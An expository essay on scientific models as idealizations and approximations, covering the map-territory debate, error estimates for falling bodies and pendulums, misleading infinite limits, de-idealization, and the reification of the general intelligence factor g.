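# Scientific models as approximations, and the error of taking them for reality

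## What scientific models are and the warning against taking them for reality

A scientific model is a description, a set of equations or a physical object that people use to represent some part of the world, which philosophers of science call the model's target system. Climate scientists model the atmosphere, economists model markets, and Watson and Crick built a metal model of DNA. No model matches its target in every respect, and scientists and philosophers have warned against forgetting this for about a century.

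The solar system makes a good first case. Since Newton, astronomers have modelled it as a set of points, each with a mass but no size, which pull on one another with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. The simplest version keeps only the Sun and one planet. The planet goes round in an ellipse, and if its own mass is small enough to ignore, the time T for one circuit follows from half the length of the ellipse, a:

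T² = 4π²a³ / GM

Here M is the mass of the Sun and G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. The product GM is a parameter, a number that the equations don't determine, so astronomers have to get it by measurement. The length of the Earth's year and the Earth's distance from the Sun are enough to calculate it. The formula can then be used to predict the length of any other planet's year. Mars is on average 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so it should take 1.524 to the power 3/2, or about 1.88, Earth years to go round, which matches the observed value.

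A model that treats the planets as points gives their positions as a function of time and disregards everything else about them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains. This omission involves no falsehood. But astronomers also describe the planets as perfect spheres, which is false, since the Earth's radius is about 21 kilometres greater at the equator than at the poles. Treating the planets as spheres gives the same orbits as treating them as points, because Newton proved that a sphere whose mass is spread evenly around its centre pulls on outside bodies as if all its mass were at that centre. The philosopher John Norton would call the system of points an idealization, meaning a separate, simpler system that stands in for the real one, and would reserve the word "approximation" for an inexact description of the real system.

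Scientists who use a model first work out what is true in the model and then apply the result to the target. The second step can be hard even when the model is a physical object that looks just like the target. Engineers can measure the drag on a 1:100 model ship very precisely by towing it through a tank, but they can't multiply by a hundred to get the drag on the real ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, and finding it is a research problem of its own.

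### Data models

The figure of 1.88 years for Mars's orbit comes from processed observations, because nobody observes an orbit directly. An observer on a moving Earth records angles on particular nights, with an imperfect instrument, through air that bends light. Near the horizon, this bending raises a planet's apparent position by about half a degree, roughly the width of the full Moon. Astronomers therefore correct the readings, throw out those they judge faulty and draw a smooth curve through the rest. The result is a data model, a cleaned, corrected and summarised version of the raw measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists test theories against data models because the raw record is usually too messy to compare with anything, so a test compares one model with another.

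This need not make the test circular. The correction for bent light depends on a model of the air, and it would be the same whatever path Mars took. Throwing out readings is riskier, because an astronomer who discards a point for lying far from the expected orbit is using the theory to select the data that were supposed to test it. Choosing a curve always involves some judgement, since many curves pass close to any finite set of points.

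### Maps as large as the country

Leaving less out of a model does not solve these problems, as two well-known jokes show. The University of Canterbury's *The Role of Models* reprints a passage from an 1893 novel by Lewis Carroll in which a character boasts of a map on the scale of "a mile to the mile". Nobody has ever unfolded it, because the farmers complained that it would shut out the sunlight, so the people now use the country itself as its own map. *Inexactitude in Science* reproduces a one-paragraph story from 1946 in which Jorge Luis Borges took the idea further. His cartographers make a map the size of their Empire, matching it point for point, but later generations find it useless and leave it to rot in the desert.

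The philosopher Josiah Royce described a logical version of the difficulty. A perfect map of England, drawn on English soil, would have to include itself, and the map within the map, and so on without end. Royce meant this as an illustration of infinity and admitted that nobody could make such a map. (The map historian Matthew Edney transcribes the passage in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), on the blog Mapping as Process.) People who build computer simulations face a more practical version, called Bonini's paradox after the business professor Charles Bonini. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the system itself.

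So a usable model has to leave things out, but that doesn't show that any particular omission is harmless. People who defend a bad model sometimes argue as if it did.

### Whitehead, Korzybski and Box

Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician who had turned to philosophy, named the mistake the "Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness" in *Science and the Modern World* (1925) and described it as "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". He was criticizing seventeenth-century physicists' picture of nature as a succession of instantaneous arrangements of matter. In this picture, every bit of matter has what Whitehead called simple location, meaning that one can say where it is by naming its region of space and stretch of time, without reference to any other region or time. The point masses in a model of the solar system have simple location.

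Whitehead accepted that the physics "worked", and he thought it astoundingly efficient as a way of organising research. He objected that philosophers had accepted the scheme as the most concrete account of what there is, which he thought led to two absurdities. If nothing in the present state of matter refers to any other time, then observing nature gives no reason to expect the law of gravitation to hold tomorrow. And if nature is only matter in motion, then roses have no scent, and poets who praise them should praise their own minds instead. David Griffin, in *Matter, Consciousness, and the Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness*, describes the common error as assuming that something abstracted from a concrete reality is the whole of it.

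Plenty of philosophers would accept that scent depends on noses without finding it absurd, and giving up simple location may not solve the problem about tomorrow. But Whitehead's general diagnosis doesn't depend on either example. The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought the intellect inevitably distorts nature in this way, whereas Whitehead thought people could avoid the error. He held that because people can't think without abstractions, they should keep criticising and revising the ones they have.

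"A map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had settled in the United States. He used the sentence in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in New Orleans on 28 December 1931. His example was a map of three cities. From west to east, the cities are Paris, Dresden and Warsaw. A map that shows them in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw will send travellers the wrong way, which could be disastrous in a war or a medical emergency.

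The example is about a bad map, and good maps are different. When Korzybski repeated the sentence in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933), he immediately added that a map, if correct, "has a similar structure to the territory", and that this explains why maps are useful. The slogan omits that half. Edney traces the omission to S. I. Hayakawa, an English professor who popularised Korzybski's ideas in 1939 and rewrote the premises without the one about structure. The short version reads like a general suspicion of maps, but Korzybski was explaining which inferences a map can support. For example, a traveller can rely on a map for the order of the cities if the map has that order right.

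Korzybski was arguing against habits of language. He believed words such as "space" and "time", or "body" and "mind", split things that are not separate in the world, and he blamed much human trouble on an either-or logic he traced to Aristotle. He built a movement, general semantics, on these ideas. It grew into what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *general semantics* calls a "confused and confusing" system of psychotherapy, and its critics regarded it as pseudoscience. Edney finds the map metaphor muddled because the map sometimes stands for a whole language and sometimes for a single statement. These complaints are fair, but they don't refute the point about Dresden.

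In a 1976 paper, "Science and Statistics", the statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong, and in later work he added that some are useful. He complained that some statisticians force every problem into one or two routine techniques without asking whether the assumptions fit, and that others develop theory for its own sake and end up redefining the problem instead of solving it. He observed that nature has never contained an exact straight line or an exact bell curve, yet scientists who assume them often get results that are near enough. He therefore advised scientists not to expect to reach a correct model by adding more and more detail, and to watch for what is importantly wrong, since he saw no sense in worrying about mice when there are tigers about. This advice was part of his view of research as a cycle of fitting a model, criticising it and revising it.

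The history of planetary astronomy supports Box's view. According to a February 2008 comment under the blog post *When all the models are wrong*, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys remarked that there was probably seldom if ever a time when a Newtonian model of planetary motion would have passed a significance test, which checks whether the mismatch with the data is too large to put down to chance. The models had always left out something, such as the pull of another planet or the bulge at an equator. Astronomers rightly kept the theory anyway.

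### Cox's objection

David Cox, another British statistician, objected in 1995 that if every model is wrong, calling a model wrong is uninformative. "The very word model implies simplification and idealization," he wrote, in a the passage that *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) quotes with approval. Thaddeus Tarpey goes further in the abstract of a talk, which the statistician Andrew Gelman posted as *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*. Tarpey treats a model as a means of getting information out of data, so he asks whether the approximation is good, and he argues that the notion of a "wrong" model can itself lead people to wrong conclusions. The Strategy Bridge's *Right, Wrong, & Relevant* complains that planners quote Box as an excuse to accept a wrong model without examining it, since all models are wrong.

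Cox is right about the meaning of the word, but people who would readily agree with him still act as if their model were exact. His remark was a comment on a paper by Chris Chatfield about one such habit. Statisticians often search a data set for a model that fits, then calculate their uncertainty as though they had known all along that this model was the right one. This makes the error bars too narrow. They can make this mistake without believing that the model is perfect, because the assumption is built into the calculation.

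As an example, Buja and colleagues fitted a linear model relating the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts to features of the tract. They divided each feature's estimated effect by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. A ratio above about 2 is usually taken as evidence of a real association. The textbook formula for the standard error assumes that the true relation is linear and that the scatter around it is the same everywhere. The ratio for industrial use of buildings was 2.8 with that formula, but 1.5 to 1.6 with methods that drop both assumptions, too low to count as evidence of an association. The ratio for vacant property also fell, from 5.1 to 3.4 or a little less, but stayed above 2.

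The same false assumptions, applied to the same data, undermined one conclusion but not the other. Neither "All models are wrong" nor Cox's reply distinguishes these two cases. Box's advice about what is importantly wrong comes closer, if "importantly" means important for the conclusion someone wants to draw.

### The error stated exactly

Hardly anyone mistakes a model for its target outright. The mathematician Eric Temple Bell, who in 1933 published a map metaphor much like Korzybski's, asked whether anyone had heard of even the drunkest driver trying to get from one town to the next by crawling across the map. He was attacking numerologists, who he thought made a similar mistake with numbers. But Bell also imagined a mapmaker who carelessly leaves out a precipice that cuts across the highway. A driver who trusts that map in the dark will probably break his neck. He knows the map is a piece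 of paper, but he mistakenly infers from its unbroken line that the road is unbroken. That inference is safe only if the mapmaker has marked every precipice.

Treating planets as spheres can mislead in a similar way. An astronomer who models the Earth as a perfect sphere will predict next year's position of Mars very well, because the Earth's bulge hardly affects the prediction. But the Sun and the Moon pull on that bulge and swing the Earth's axis slowly round, once in about 26,000 years. If the astronomer concludes from the same model that Polaris will always mark north, the conclusion is false, because the model leaves out the bulge that makes the axis move.

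People mistake a model for reality when they draw a conclusion about the system being modeled that follows only if the model is exact, without checking that the model is close enough in the respect that matters for that conclusion. Treating a quantity in a model as a thing that exists in the world, which philosophers call reification, is a special case of this mistake.

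## How an inexact model can describe the world accurately

A body that falls through air picks up speed more slowly than it would in a vacuum. Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses this case to illustrate his distinction between approximations and idealizations. He assumes that the air's resistance grows in proportion to the speed v, so that a body of unit mass obeys the equation

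dv/dt = g − kv

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared, and k measures how strongly the air resists. If the body starts from rest, its speed after a time t is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, when kt is small, each term of this series is much smaller than the one before it, so the first term alone, v = gt, is close to the full sum. The equation v = gt is an approximation when it is used to describe the real body falling through air. It is also the exact law for an imagined body falling in a vacuum, and a physicist who substitutes that body for the real one is using an idealization.

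The formula is equally accurate in both uses, but the imagined body has further properties, which the real body may not share. In a vacuum the speed keeps rising for as long as the fall lasts, whereas in air it levels off at g/k. Norton points out that whether one system can stand in for another depends on the property in question. A clay brick is a good substitute for a wooden block for studying how blocks stack, but a bad one for studying how they float.

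### Estimating the error

Suppose k is 0.01 per second. After 2 seconds, v = gt gives 19.6 metres per second and the full solution gives 19.4, so the error is 1%. The error passes 10% after 19.4 seconds, when v = gt gives 190 metres per second and the full solution gives 173. After 100 seconds, v = gt is 58% too high.

Someone who couldn't solve the equation could still estimate when the error reaches 1% and 10% from the first term that v = gt leaves out. That term is gkt²/2, and dividing it by gt gives a fractional error of kt/2. This reaches 1% at 2 seconds and 10% at 20 seconds, which is nearly right. The series for v has alternating signs, and its terms shrink as long as kt is less than 2, so the error can't be larger than the first omitted term. Including that term cuts the error at 20 seconds from about 10% to 0.7%.

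The error estimate accounts only for effects included in the fuller equation. For most objects moving fast through air, resistance grows more nearly as the square of the speed, so a real body would not be travelling at exactly 173 metres per second after 19.4 seconds either, and no term in the series corrects for this. Because this kind of estimate only compares a model with a better one, someone still has to find out how accurate the better one is.

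### Domain of validity

A pendulum of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical, obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ

with θ in radians. This equation has no simple solution, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly the same number when the angle is small. The time for one full swing then comes out as

T₀ = 2π√(l/g)

which doesn't depend on how wide the swing is. In fact wide swings take longer, because sin θ is smaller than θ and gravity pulls the weight back less strongly than the formula assumes. When the pendulum swings out to 10 degrees on each side, the formula gives a period about 0.2% too short. At 60 degrees it is about 7% too short, according to the exact values that Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, tabulates, and at 90 degrees about 15%.

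Whether 0.2% matters depends on what the period is for. A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its error stays below what a given purpose allows, so one formula can have several. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, put the typical error of a stopwatch measurement at 0.1%. A student who wants the formula to be at least that accurate has to keep the swing below 7 degrees, while someone who can tolerate a 1% error can go to about 23. A clock needs a smaller swing because its errors build up over time. A clock built to the formula with a 10-degree swing would lose nearly three minutes a day. The pendulums of antique astronomical clocks swing less than 1.5 degrees, according to Lima and Arun, which would bring the loss under four seconds a day. Accumulated error can spoil a model quickly. Graber-Mitchell (2018) calculates in *Finding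 the period of a simple pendulum* that at 45 degrees the formula is half a period out of step after about 13 swings.

The first neglected term estimates the error here too. The series for sin θ begins θ − θ³/6, and over a whole swing the omitted θ³/6 lengthens the period by a fraction θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the widest angle. Bernoulli found this correction in 1749. At 10 degrees it is 0.19%, correct to two figures. At 60 degrees it is 6.9%, while the true period is 7.3% longer than T₀.

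It falls short at 60 degrees because the remaining corrections to the period all have the same sign, so they add up instead of partly cancelling. Gatland shows how to get a guaranteed range anyway. He writes the exact period as

T/T₀ = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + …

where x is the sine of half the widest angle. Every term is positive, so stopping anywhere gives a period that is too short. The coefficients (1/4, 9/64 and so on) get steadily smaller, so a calculation that keeps 9/64 for all the later terms gives a period that is too long, and that sum is easy to do. At 60 degrees the two calculations put the period between 1.0713 and 1.0742 times T₀. The exact figure is 1.0732, but nobody needs it to know that the range is right.

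### When the neglected terms are not small

These methods depend on the later terms being small, or at least on knowing how large they are. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians used Newton's law to calculate how fast the Moon's elliptical orbit should turn in its own plane. They kept only the first-order terms and got about half the observed rate. The astronomer John Herschel later wrote that this shook people's faith in the theory of gravity. When Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation to second order, he found the missing half. The error came from neglecting a term about as large as the one they had kept, not from Newton's law. Luo and Chua (2026) retell the story in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*.

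Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, is a harder case. Physicists calculate with it by adding up the first few terms of a series, and the results agree extremely well with experiment. For the electron's magnetism they have reached the fifth term, which required evaluating 12,672 diagrams. But they have strong reasons to think that the full series doesn't converge to any value. At best, adding terms brings the sum closer to the right answer at first and then moves it further away.

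Antoniou and Thébault (2024), in *Theories Without Models*, call a simplification controlled if scientists can explain why its effect is negligible. Their example is the small-angle pendulum. They argue that cutting off the series in quantum electrodynamics is uncontrolled, because no mathematical technique had yet tied the series to a unique exact solution, and they conclude that the theory has no models in the usual sense. This conclusion depends on a definition that requires a model to follow from its theory strictly or by controlled steps, and they accept that a reader could reject the definition instead. Under either definition, a student can work out in advance where the pendulum formula will fail, whereas physicists know that quantum electrodynamics is accurate mainly because they have compared its results with measurements.

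### Limits that mislead

Many idealizations come from taking some quantity to an extreme. A vacuum is the case where k shrinks to zero, and there the system behaves as the trend leads us to expect. Norton shows that this doesn't always happen. A growing colony of bacteria follows an exponential law only roughly, because bacteria come in whole numbers. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. But an infinite colony doesn't follow the law perfectly, because the law then becomes "infinity = infinity", which is useless.

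His clearest examples are geometrical. One is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with a half-sphere on each end, whose cylinder is made longer and longer. When the cylinder has length a, the capsule's surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. The ratio of area to volume is 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and it approaches 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

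A sphere of radius 1, stretched further and further in one direction, becomes an ellipsoid whose shape also approaches the infinite cylinder. If a is half its length, its volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The capsule's rounded ends become a negligible part of the whole as it grows, but an ellipsoid tapers along its entire length however long it is. Using the infinite cylinder to calculate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer 15% too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further wouldn't reduce the error.

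Sometimes a quantity approaches a limit, but no system exists at that limit. A sphere of radius r has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows. Zero is an excellent approximation of the ratio for a huge sphere, but it isn't the ratio of an infinite sphere. There is no infinite sphere, because its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no two points in space are infinitely far apart.

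Physicists meet the same problem when they imagine infinitely many particles. Norton describes a row of equal masses joined by springs. If the row is finite and at rest, it stays at rest until something disturbs it. If it is infinite, the equations also allow it to start moving by itself, gaining energy that has no source. Each mass gets its push from the next one along. This can't happen in a finite row because nothing pushes the last mass, but an infinite row has no last mass.

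### Whether boiling needs infinitely many molecules

This matters most for phase transitions, which are abrupt changes such as boiling. Thermodynamics describes them with quantities that jump or become infinite at an exact temperature. Statistical mechanics derives the same quantities from the behaviour of the molecules, but for any finite number of molecules they change smoothly, however steeply. A true jump appears only as the number of molecules goes to infinity, even though the water in a kettle boils with a finite number.

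Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues that thermodynamics doesn't reduce to statistical mechanics at critical points, because this limit breaks down there. He also rejects the philosopher Craig Callender's argument that taking the limit leads physicists into mistakes. Several philosophers have since claimed that the infinite system is indispensable. Norton and Jeremy Butterfield disagree. According to James Fraser's summary, they reply that the limit succeeds because of features that infinite systems share with large finite ones.

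Norton illustrates this with the curves (x/L)²ⁿ, where n is a whole number. Each curve is smooth, but as n grows, the curves get closer to a box with a flat floor and vertical walls at x = L and x = −L. When n is only 1,000, the curve's height is about two billionths at a point 1% inside the wall and over 400 million at a point 1% outside it. The box describes that curve extremely well, and we don't have to suppose that a curve with infinite n exists. Something similar happens in the renormalization group, a set of methods that physicists use to explain why very different substances behave alike near their critical points. These methods repeatedly group particles into clusters and redescribe the system in terms of those clusters. Norton shows that these steps make sense only for a finite number of particles.

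He adds that a genuine jump in a real substance would refute the atomic theory of matter, because it would show that the substance wasn't made of finitely many atoms. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who reported that experiments on deliberately small samples show rounded transitions where the infinite system has sharp ones.

Norton seems to be right about what the calculations use. Batterman starts from the fact that the function in the limit differs in kind from every function before it, and Norton doesn't deny this. Their remaining disagreement is partly about the word "reduction". Butterfield holds that a phenomenon can be new and robust at the large scale and still reduce to the behaviour of the parts. If so, the sharpness of the limit does little to settle whether the phenomenon reduces.

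### Putting the details back

Scientists who know which simplification they have made can sometimes undo it and check whether the result still holds. If it does, the result didn't depend on the simplification. In a 1985 paper, the philosopher Ernan McMullin discussed what he called Galilean idealization, in which a scientist deliberately simplifies a problem to make it tractable and can later put back what was left out. Philosophers now call putting it back de-idealization.

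Luo and Chua give the standard example. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It treats the molecules as having no size and exerting no forces on one another. Johannes van der Waals's equation puts both features back:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

In the van der Waals equation, the parameter a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law, so we can compare the two equations to see when the simpler law is accurate enough to use. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0°C, their pressures differ by about half a per cent if the gas fills 22.4 litres. If the gas is compressed into one litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 13% higher than the van der Waals equation does.

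Many philosophers doubt that science usually works like this. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argue that scientists rarely begin with a full description of the world and subtract from it. They begin with a simple model, so they have no fuller description to go back to. Collin Rice argues that the false assumptions in a model are often so entangled that nobody can remove them one at a time. Angela Potochnik argues that idealizations in science are "rampant" and "unchecked". She says scientists often don't want to remove them, because a simplified model may show the causes they care about more clearly than a detailed one.

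Luo and Chua agree that nobody ever has a complete description of a target system to compare a model with, but they deny that anyone needs one. In their view, a model gains support whenever scientists show that it comes close to something less idealized in the respects that matter for their purpose. Van der Waals's equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but chemists can learn a good deal about the ideal gas law from it. Physicists already work with effective theories, which they expect to fail outside a certain range.

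This weaker kind of de-idealization can work even when no one can remove the simplification directly. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry was producing the singularity, but the equations were too hard for them to relax the assumption a little at a time. Instead, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used different mathematics to prove that singularities occur without any such symmetry. Their theorems assumed that a surface from which light can't escape outwards had already formed. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that such surfaces do form under general conditions. The theorems define a singularity as a path that ends and can't be continued, which isn't quite the same as infinite curvature. The early models and the theorems therefore describe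 closely related features, but perhaps not exactly the same one.

Luo and Chua also count comparison with measurements as evidence for a model, if it goes on long enough for scientists to see which refinements shrink the gap. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, with an electron circling a fixed nucleus, matched a measured constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity and accounted for finer detail in the spectrum. But no refinement removed other discrepancies, and physicists gave the model up. Most physicists at first thought the Ising model, a grid of points that can each be in one of two states, was irrelevant to real magnets. In the 1960s they used it to calculate an exponent that describes how a fluid's pressure varies with its volume at the critical temperature. It gave 5.2, older theories gave 3, and experiments suggested about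 4.2, so the Ising model was only slightly closer. Physicists accepted it because later refinements and better experiments brought the calculated and measured values closer together.

Whether this last practice counts as de-idealization is debatable, and Luo and Chua say they don't mind if a stricter reader calls it something else. Their examples all come from physics, where scientists often have a more realistic theory available. An economist who wants to know what a model of perfectly rational buyers gets wrong has nothing as good as van der Waals's equation. Still, the reply seems right on its main point, that checking a particular idealization can be useful even though, as the critics show, scientists can't remove every idealization and often don't try.

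### A universe without matter

Mulder (2026), in *The spacetime/matter-dichotomy in the early universe*, argues that some physicists and philosophers have recently mistaken an idealized system for the full system it represents. The case concerns a family of theories that cosmologists use to describe inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe. These theories modify Einstein's general relativity and contain one extra ingredient. Physicists can write them in two mathematical forms, the Jordan frame and the Einstein frame. The original equations build the extra ingredient into the curvature of spacetime, but in the Einstein frame it looks like an ordinary matter field. An exact mathematical transformation turns one form into the other, which has led some people to conclude that nothing in nature settles where spacetime ends and matter begins, and that physicists draw the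 line by convention.

Mulder replies that the exact equivalence holds in a universe that contains only gravity, which is an idealization in Norton's sense. The real universe also contains the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. If physicists add the Higgs field to each form in the simplest standard way, they get two different theories. Translating the Jordan-frame version into the Einstein frame makes the Higgs field's behaviour depend on the extra ingredient, and rescaling the field doesn't remove that dependence. The difference is far too small to matter for calculations about inflation, so cosmologists are right to leave the Higgs field out of them, but Mulder argues that a negligible difference doesn't make the two theories identical.

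A defender of the convention can restore exact equivalence by adding the Higgs field to one form first and then translating the whole theory, matter included, into the other. Mulder accepts this but says it makes the conventionalist's claim trivial, because anyone can rewrite any field theory in new variables and call the result a rival description. Whether the claim is trivial depends on what makes two descriptions rivals, which the Higgs calculation doesn't settle. The calculation does show that the equivalence of the gravity-only models isn't enough to establish that the choice of form is a convention. The argument for a convention requires the two forms to be exactly equivalent, whereas cosmologists can use those models as long as they give nearly the right numbers.

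## Treating parts of a model as things in the world

A physicist can measure the speed v in the equation for a falling body with a ruler and a clock, without relying on the equation. But many models contain variables that nobody can measure separately. A researcher calculates such a variable from data in order to summarise them, which is harmless. Then people name the summary, start using the name for whatever produces the data, and explain the data by citing that cause. They have now reified the variable, and their explanation is circular because the variable was calculated from the same data.

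The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index calculated from the share prices of thirty large American companies, is a simple example. "Shares fell today because the Dow fell" treats an average of share prices as the cause of their fall. Traders who see the index drop may well sell, but that is a claim about traders and needs separate evidence. Few people make this mistake with the Dow because everyone knows it is an average. The mistake is easier to make when the summary comes from harder mathematics and its name already means something in ordinary speech, as "intelligence" does.

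### How factor analysis finds a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. This is one of the firmest results in psychology. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century data sets and found that the test scores correlated positively in every one.

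Spearman explained the pattern with a model in which each score has two parts. If all scores are rescaled to have the same average and spread, a person's score on test i is

score = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here each person has a single value of g for all the tests. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the score on test i depends on g, and sᵢ covers everything specific to that test. Because the tests have only g in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ.

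Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Suppose four tests correlate like this:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C | | | 0.42 |

The square of A's loading is the product of A's correlations with B and C, divided by the correlation between B and C: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. A's loading is therefore 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.6 for D. The model might not have fit these data, because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. If AB is the correlation between A and B, and so on, the model requires AB × CD, AC × BD and AD × BC to be equal, and all three are 0.302.

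The average of the squared loadings is the share of the differences in scores that g accounts for. It is 57.5% in this example, and Deary and colleagues put it at about 40% for real tests. In real data, two memory tests also correlate more than g alone would predict, so psychologists usually fit a hierarchy, with abilities such as memory and speed in the middle and g at the top.

So far g is only a compact description of a table of correlations. Spearman went further and suggested that a kind of mental energy produced the correlations, and later psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size as causes.

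### Gould's charge of reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked this step in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of turning a mathematical axis into a "thing" in the brain that was partly inherited and could be used to rank people. He also pointed out that a statistician can draw factors as axes through a cloud of test scores and rotate them without changing the correlations they reproduce. When the American psychologist Louis Thurstone rotated the axes so that each ran through a cluster of similar tests, he got several separate abilities and no g. Gould concluded from this that g couldn't be a real property of the mind.

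The rotation argument proves less than Gould thought, because it shows only that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either g or Thurstone's abilities. Since the clusters correlate, a second round of factor analysis brings g back at a higher level. Deary and colleagues also reject Gould's claim that the method makes g inevitable. If every correlation is positive, the standard methods will produce a leading factor on which all the tests score positively, but nothing in the methods makes the correlations positive.

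Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, agreed with Gould that factors aren't physical things and denied that factor analysts generally think they are. He compared factors to abstractions such as gravity and mass, which help describe physical events. He called the claim that a factor is a cause "only a hypothesis to be later confirmed or disconfirmed". This is a good answer to the charge that factor analysis itself is a fallacy. But *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* complains that researchers regularly conflate the statistical g with the theoretical one. As a hypothesis, a single cause has to compete with other explanations of the same correlations.

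### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, wanted to try Spearman's method on scores whose causes he already knew. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he represented each test by a set of dice and each boy's score by the total rolled. Two tests correlate if some dice count towards both. If one uses 20 dice, the other uses 21 and they share 5, the correlation is 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

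Thomson spread 145 dice over ten tests. Of these, 109 counted towards one test only, and none of the other 36 counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. For comparison, he calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have one, in the form of 19 dice that counted towards every test. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take over a thousand pupils to tell them apart. He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's own criterion, which should come out close to 1 if there is a general factor. It came to 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01. (Corrections for sampling error can push it above 1.)

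Thomson had chosen his arrangement of dice carefully, but he later found a version that didn't need this. He supposed that the mind contains a large number N of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws at random on some fraction of them. Tests that use fractions p₁ and p₂ will share about p₁p₂N bonds, so their correlation is

p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If test A uses 81% of the bonds, B 64%, C 49% and D 36%, this formula gives exactly the correlations in the table above. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) compared a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and found the two statistically indistinguishable, although the models describe the brain very differently.

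Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only cut general ability into pieces, since any bond can help with any test, and that the fraction of bonds a test uses, p, is its g loading under another name. The algebra partly supports this, because the combined strength of all a person's bonds has a correlation of √p with each test. This is exactly the test's loading, so Thomson's model does contain a quantity that behaves like g. But that quantity is a total, which two people can reach with different strengths and weaknesses, and nothing in the model corresponds to a single source of energy that could be increased to improve every score.

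The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised better objections to the bonds themselves. They pointed out that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks look very similar. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest. These facts make random sampling an unlikely account of the mind, but they don't justify Spearman's inference from the pattern of correlations to a single cause. Thomson warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, since he had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't establish whether it was real.

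### Abilities that help each other grow

Another explanation comes from ecology. In a healthy lake, the water may be clear, the fish plentiful and the plants varied, because each of these helps the others. Measurements of many lakes could then yield a strong general factor without any single "lake quality" causing it. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that mental abilities develop in a similar way. For example, a better memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient.

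In their model, each ability xᵢ grows until it levels off, according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The number aᵢ sets how fast the ability grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus help from the rest. With sixteen abilities, limits of 3 and every M equal to 0.05, each ability levels off at 12.

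Now let the sixteen limits vary from person to person, independently of one another and by the same amount. Solving the sixteen equations gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 ΣK) / 1.05

where ΣK is the sum of all sixteen limits. Every ability now contains that sum, so any two abilities correlate at 0.51, even though the limits don't correlate at all. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, they got correlations close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well. They got much the same picture when they removed the mutual help and made the limits themselves correlate at 0.5, as a common cause would. With neither, the correlations were close to zero.

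In this model, the sum of the limits takes the place of g, but one person may have a high sum because of memory and another because of language. Some versions of the model are mathematically equivalent to a factor model when everyone takes the tests once. Other versions, such as one in which the abilities strengthen each other in a ring, are not equivalent, so better data could in principle distinguish them from a factor model.

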